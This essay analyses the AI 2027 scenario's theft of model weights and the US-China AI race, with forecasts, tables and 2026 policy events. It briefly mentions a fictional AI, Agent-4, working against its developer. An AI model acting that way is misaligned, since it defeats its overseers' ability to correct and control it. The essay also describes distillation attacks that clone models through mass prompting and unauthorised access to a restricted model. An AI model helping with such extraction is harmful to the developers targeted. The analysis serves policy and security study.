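As of December 2026, no leading American lab has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen its weights. Given what Dean's respondents thought about detection, this is only weak evidence that no state has. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, but Meta had been sharing them with outside researchers, so we can learn little from the leak about how well a company can protect a secret model.

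In April 2026, unauthorised users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking abilities. They could use the model but didn't get its weights. That is a much less serious failure than the one in AI 2027, because a company can cut off a user's access once it finds out but can't take back stolen weights. The incident still shows that limiting a dangerous model to a few organisations doesn't guarantee that only those organisations will use it.

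### Copying a model through its answers

A rival may not need to steal the weights, because distillation, which OpenBrain uses to improve its own models, also works with the outputs of another company's model. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent about $600 training Alpaca, a version of LLaMA, on 52,000 outputs from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and it behaved a lot like ChatGPT. Behaving like a chatbot is easier than matching its abilities. WLUG's *Phrase Of The Week*, a post on a Linux group's mailing list, cites newer cases from the technology site Ars Technica, including Google's report in February 2026 that attackers had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times while trying to clone it. The post adds that many Americans now worry about Chinese companies using distillation to train their models.

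Limits on file transfers are little help here. A collection of 100,000 answers of 1,000 words each would be about 600 megabytes, or one five-thousandth the size of Agent-2's file. A real effort might need far more answers, but requesting them would look like ordinary use of the product. To stop this, the company would have to recognise which customers were collecting answers.

Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, and in AI 2027 OpenBrain doesn't sell access to Agent-2. Chinese companies could distil Agent-1, which is public, but they would need insiders to collect Agent-2's outputs. That makes stealing the weights more attractive than it would be if Agent-2 were public.

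How much a rival could gain from a model's outputs also depends on where the model's ability comes from. A small collection of answers can't replace the enormous first stage of training on text, if most of the ability comes from that stage. But if it comes mostly from reinforcement learning, a rival with a decent model of its own could gain a great deal from good examples of the trained model's behaviour. Agent-2 is improving mainly through reinforcement learning in early 2027, so its outputs should be unusually valuable. The LessWrong reader who had commented on the draft thought Dean's forecast had overlooked this, but expected it to make only a moderate difference to the outcome.

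## What the theft changes in the race between the United States and China

China remains behind while it waits to steal Agent-2. In mid-2026, when its intelligence agencies start planning the theft in earnest, DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain. China has about 12% of the world's computing power for AI, from smuggled Taiwanese chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind the best. The General Secretary has long been suspicious of software companies, but he now commits to AI and starts merging the country's research into one effort led by DeepCent. More than 80% of new chips go to the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a hardened site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

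DeepCent is still losing ground on algorithms because its weaker models help less with research. The AI Futures Project estimates that stealing Agent-1 could speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. But China's hackers expect to get perhaps one chance to steal a model, and Agent-2 would be more valuable than Agent-1.

### Agent-1 now or Agent-2 later

Suppose China's leaders want as much algorithmic progress as possible between July 2026 and June 2027, measured in months of work by human researchers without AI. DeepCent's own models multiply its research speed by about 1.3 until the end of February and by 1.5 after that, roughly in line with Dean's estimates. Stealing Agent-1 would make the multiplier 1.5 from the start, and stealing Agent-2 would make it 3 from March.

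| Plan | Calculation | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 8 × 1.3 + 4 × 1.5 | 16.4 |
| Steal Agent-1 in July 2026 | 12 × 1.5 | 18 |
| Steal Agent-2 in February 2027 | 8 × 1.3 + 4 × 3 | 22.4 |

Stealing Agent-1 adds 1.6 months, and stealing Agent-2 adds 6. If an attempt to steal Agent-1 in July has an 80% chance of success (a made-up figure), China does better to wait for Agent-2 as long as an attempt in February has more than about a 21% chance. Waiting would be a mistake only if OpenBrain's security improved a great deal in the meantime.

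But the result depends heavily on how much Agent-1 speeds up research, and its later versions double the pace. If DeepCent could train its stolen copy to that level immediately, it would have 24 months of progress by the end of June, and a thief who had waited for Agent-2 wouldn't catch up until mid-August. So waiting isn't clearly better by the scenario's numbers. Waiting also lets China move more of its chips into the CDZ before it provokes the United States, an advantage that AI 2027 doesn't list among the leaders' reasons.

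### How Washington retaliates

Shortly before the theft, the President turns down a proposal to nationalise OpenBrain and settles for stricter security terms in its military contract. After the theft, the White House puts military and intelligence staff on the company's security team and the President authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent.

The attacks do no serious immediate damage. By then the CDZ holds 40% of China's AI computing power, has no outside connections and keeps its teams separate. Both countries move forces around Taiwan, whose chip maker TSMC still supplies more than 80% of American AI chips.

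Dean's figures make the failure believable. He measures an AI's "hacking horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a top team of five professionals. Ten people at a security workshop judged that three months of sabotage would gain the United States an extra month's lead only if American AI had a horizon about 23 times that of Chinese AI. In April 2027, OpenBrain's horizon is 24 hours and DeepCent's is 10, a ratio of 2.4. The ratio reaches 50 only in December, when Dean expects American sabotage to slow DeepCent by 40%.

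His estimates of Chinese sabotage are less consistent. In his table, sabotage slows OpenBrain by 3% in August 2027, but a footnote gives OpenBrain's multiplier as 25 instead of 27.78, a 10% reduction. Either way, sabotage has little effect on the race before the end of the year.

### What a stolen checkpoint is worth

DeepCent gets Agent-2 as it was on the day of the theft in February. It can put copies to work on research immediately and continue training the model itself. It doesn't get OpenBrain's later updates or any more chips to run the copies on.

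OpenBrain has about twice DeepCent's computing power, and DeepCent's chips are harder to use. According to AI 2027, they are lower in quality on average, so DeepCent needs more of them, and different types are hard to connect efficiently. The chips not made by Nvidia also lack its CUDA software, which makes the training code slower and more likely to fail. The stolen Agent-2 fixes most of these problems within about a month, since the work mostly takes effort and testing. That seems reasonable for a model nearly as good as the best research engineers. But Agent-2 can't fix the shortage of chips, and OpenBrain has Agent-3 by March.

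Dean's research progress multipliers show DeepCent briefly almost keeping pace.

| Date | OpenBrain | DeepCent | DeepCent as a share of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 75% |
| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 40% |

By August DeepCent is two months behind instead of six. China has 10% of the world's AI computing power, compared with 20% for OpenBrain and 70% for all American companies together.

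DeepCent can stay two months behind even though OpenBrain moves 2.5 times as fast, because the lead measures how long ago OpenBrain was where DeepCent is now. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June, the same as DeepCent's in August, so DeepCent is repeating OpenBrain's progress at the same speed, two months later.

OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent has shrunk from six months in 2026 to two months, but it now represents more research. With a multiplier between 10 and 25, OpenBrain does 20 to 50 months' worth of human research in two months. The six-month lead, at a multiplier between 1.5 and 2, was worth only 9 to 12 months of research.

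### "Two months behind" and the decision about Agent-4

In October 2027, OpenBrain's safety researchers have evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and they ask a committee of executives and officials to stop using it. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings, one in which the committee votes 6–4 to carry on and one in which it votes 6–4 to slow down.

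The slowdown ending gives an idea of how much time a pause would take. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer models, and by January 2028 it has an aligned model about as capable as Agent-4 was three months earlier, in October. A two-month lead is too short for that, and DeepCent has caught up by December, but a six-month lead would have been enough. Two members changing sides would reverse the committee's 6–4 vote, so the theft could easily have decided the outcome.

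I doubt the theft explains the whole decision, however, because the Americans also refuse to stop when their lead is growing. In the ending where they carry on, DeepCent has fallen three months behind by November, and China offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning. The committee also had another way to protect the American lead. In the slowdown ending, the government shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's leading American rivals and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. The theft made a pause riskier, but some of the people in charge would probably have opposed one anyway.

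### Does China want what OpenBrain has?

Andrew Lohn, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April 2026 that China's motives for stealing American AI were "mixed". In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) said they had been limited until recently but were growing. The best models now offered an advantage in hacking. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public, so China would have to steal it to find out what it could do. The companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to a spy even without the model.

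This supports the part of the story in which China steals Agent-2, because OpenBrain keeps the model secret, and secrecy gives a rival state an extra reason to steal it.

But Lohn also argued that American companies were trying to build the most capable AI almost regardless of cost, while Chinese companies were trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that were good enough. The United States had loosened its export controls, but China hadn't bought any of the newly permitted chips by the time he testified. Its government seemed to prefer building up domestic suppliers, even if that meant shortages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told a House committee that month that Chinese policymakers were aiming for a general-purpose technology to boost the whole economy, not human-level AI (Chan, 2026).

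Yusuf Mahmood, a witness at the same hearing, disagreed about how much theft mattered. He described a state-backed campaign to extract American technology and estimated that China was about seven months behind. Lohn's estimate was about half a year, so both were close to the six months in AI 2027. China can want a technology for its economy and still steal it. It is harder to support the claim that its leaders would risk a confrontation over Taiwan for a model whose main use is to build better models. They would first have to care about that race, and in AI 2027 they do because the General Secretary changes his mind in mid-2026.

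In April 2026, FutureSearch found China's expected role "noticeably absent" and took this as evidence that it would matter less than the scenario supposed. That was a little early to judge, because China doesn't begin its national AI push in AI 2027 until the middle of that year, and FutureSearch allowed that the public might not know what China was doing. Still, Chinese AI didn't look much like a single national project in June. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight models and treats them as a serious threat to American security. Having good models of its own reduces what China would gain by stealing one, but a gap of six or seven months is still worth closing if AI is speeding up research.

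### Fewer chips and more targets

China's shortage of chips may be worse than AI 2027 assumed. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The scenario's 12% covers all the AI chips in China, including imported and smuggled ones, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Anthropic concludes that Chinese developers don't have enough domestic computing power to compete. In the story, by contrast, the CDZ already has enough electricity for the world's largest single cluster in mid-2026.

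A chip shortage makes stolen weights less useful to China, because it can run fewer copies of the model. But the shortage also gives China more reason to steal them, because the weights contain the results of training that it didn't have enough chips to do itself.

Lohn named three leading American companies, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas AI 2027 has one, with rivals three to nine months behind. If several companies have comparable models, China can target the one with the weakest security and try another if that fails. That undermines the idea that it has only one chance to steal a leading model's weights. It also changes the October decision, because a company that paused could lose its lead to an American competitor within weeks, whatever China did, and only a government could make them all pause together.

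### Is it a race?

Anthropic wants the United States to be 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. It argues that a close race would push companies to release models without proper safety work and make governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that safety talks with China would go better if the United States were well ahead. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers it wants to hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the policy. But AI 2027 supports the argument about close races, since OpenBrain would still be well ahead after its three-month slowdown if it had started with a one-year lead.

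A lead in models is also easy to lose. In the story, one theft takes less than two hours and removes most of a six-month advantage. A lead in chips is harder to lose because nobody can copy a data centre over the internet, which is a good reason for Anthropic's emphasis on export controls. Neither kind of lead guarantees that the leader will use the extra time for safety, as the President's refusal in November 2027 illustrates.

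Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China aren't converging on the same path to leadership, and he rejects the idea of a single finish line. Anthropic also rejects that idea and expects a continuing contest. Being "two months behind" is frightening only if the first country to arrive gains a permanent advantage. That might be true if AI can improve itself as fast as it does in AI 2027. But a stolen checkpoint doesn't change much if China's advantage comes from cheap models used everywhere.

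Others suspect the race is partly a sales pitch. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China while both were winning large defence contracts. Scale's Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States. A financial interest doesn't make a warning false, but talk of a race can help create one, since each government has to respond to what the other seems to be preparing. AI 2027 depicts this dynamic too, with American officials preferring to increase their lead rather than negotiate, and China's overtures failing.

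### The talks of 2026

In reality, the two governments started talking earlier than they do in the story. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called for AI safeguards at the White House on 24 September 2026, while Donald Trump resisted curbs. But they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to create a channel for discussing AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

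Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The United States had tightened its chip export restrictions just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

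After a theft like the one in AI 2027, an incident channel between the United States and China could at least help stop either country from mistaking a cyberattack for the start of a war. It wouldn't prevent the theft or slow the race. In the story, China asks for limits and Washington tries to keep its advantage.

### What the forecasters recommend

In July 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends a way to avoid the race rather than predicting what will happen. In its scenario, "Plan A", the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

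Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, gives his own view of the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones and move them into data centres that both can audit. The plan assumes that both countries will try to cheat. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. Companies would continue to train models, but under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time.

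The plan would remove much of the reason for stealing Agent-2, because the permitted models would be available to everyone. The data centres' connections would also be so slow that copying the weights out would take decades. A safety team that wanted more time would no longer have to justify letting China catch up.

Alexander thinks China would agree because it has the same fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Dave Friedman sees getting China to agree as the main problem. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he argues that the concessions that would attract Beijing, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept, while a deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) is more sceptical, arguing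 that China has a history of accepting the benefits of agreements while avoiding the obligations, so joint rules would mainly hold back the United States.

Plan A's audits directly address the worry about cheating, but they don't answer Friedman. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project both think a close race makes it hard to slow down, but Anthropic wants a longer American lead, while the AI Futures Project would give most of the lead up. The choice depends partly on whether a lead would last, because if China can steal the best model whenever it becomes important enough, Washington would be giving up less than it thinks.
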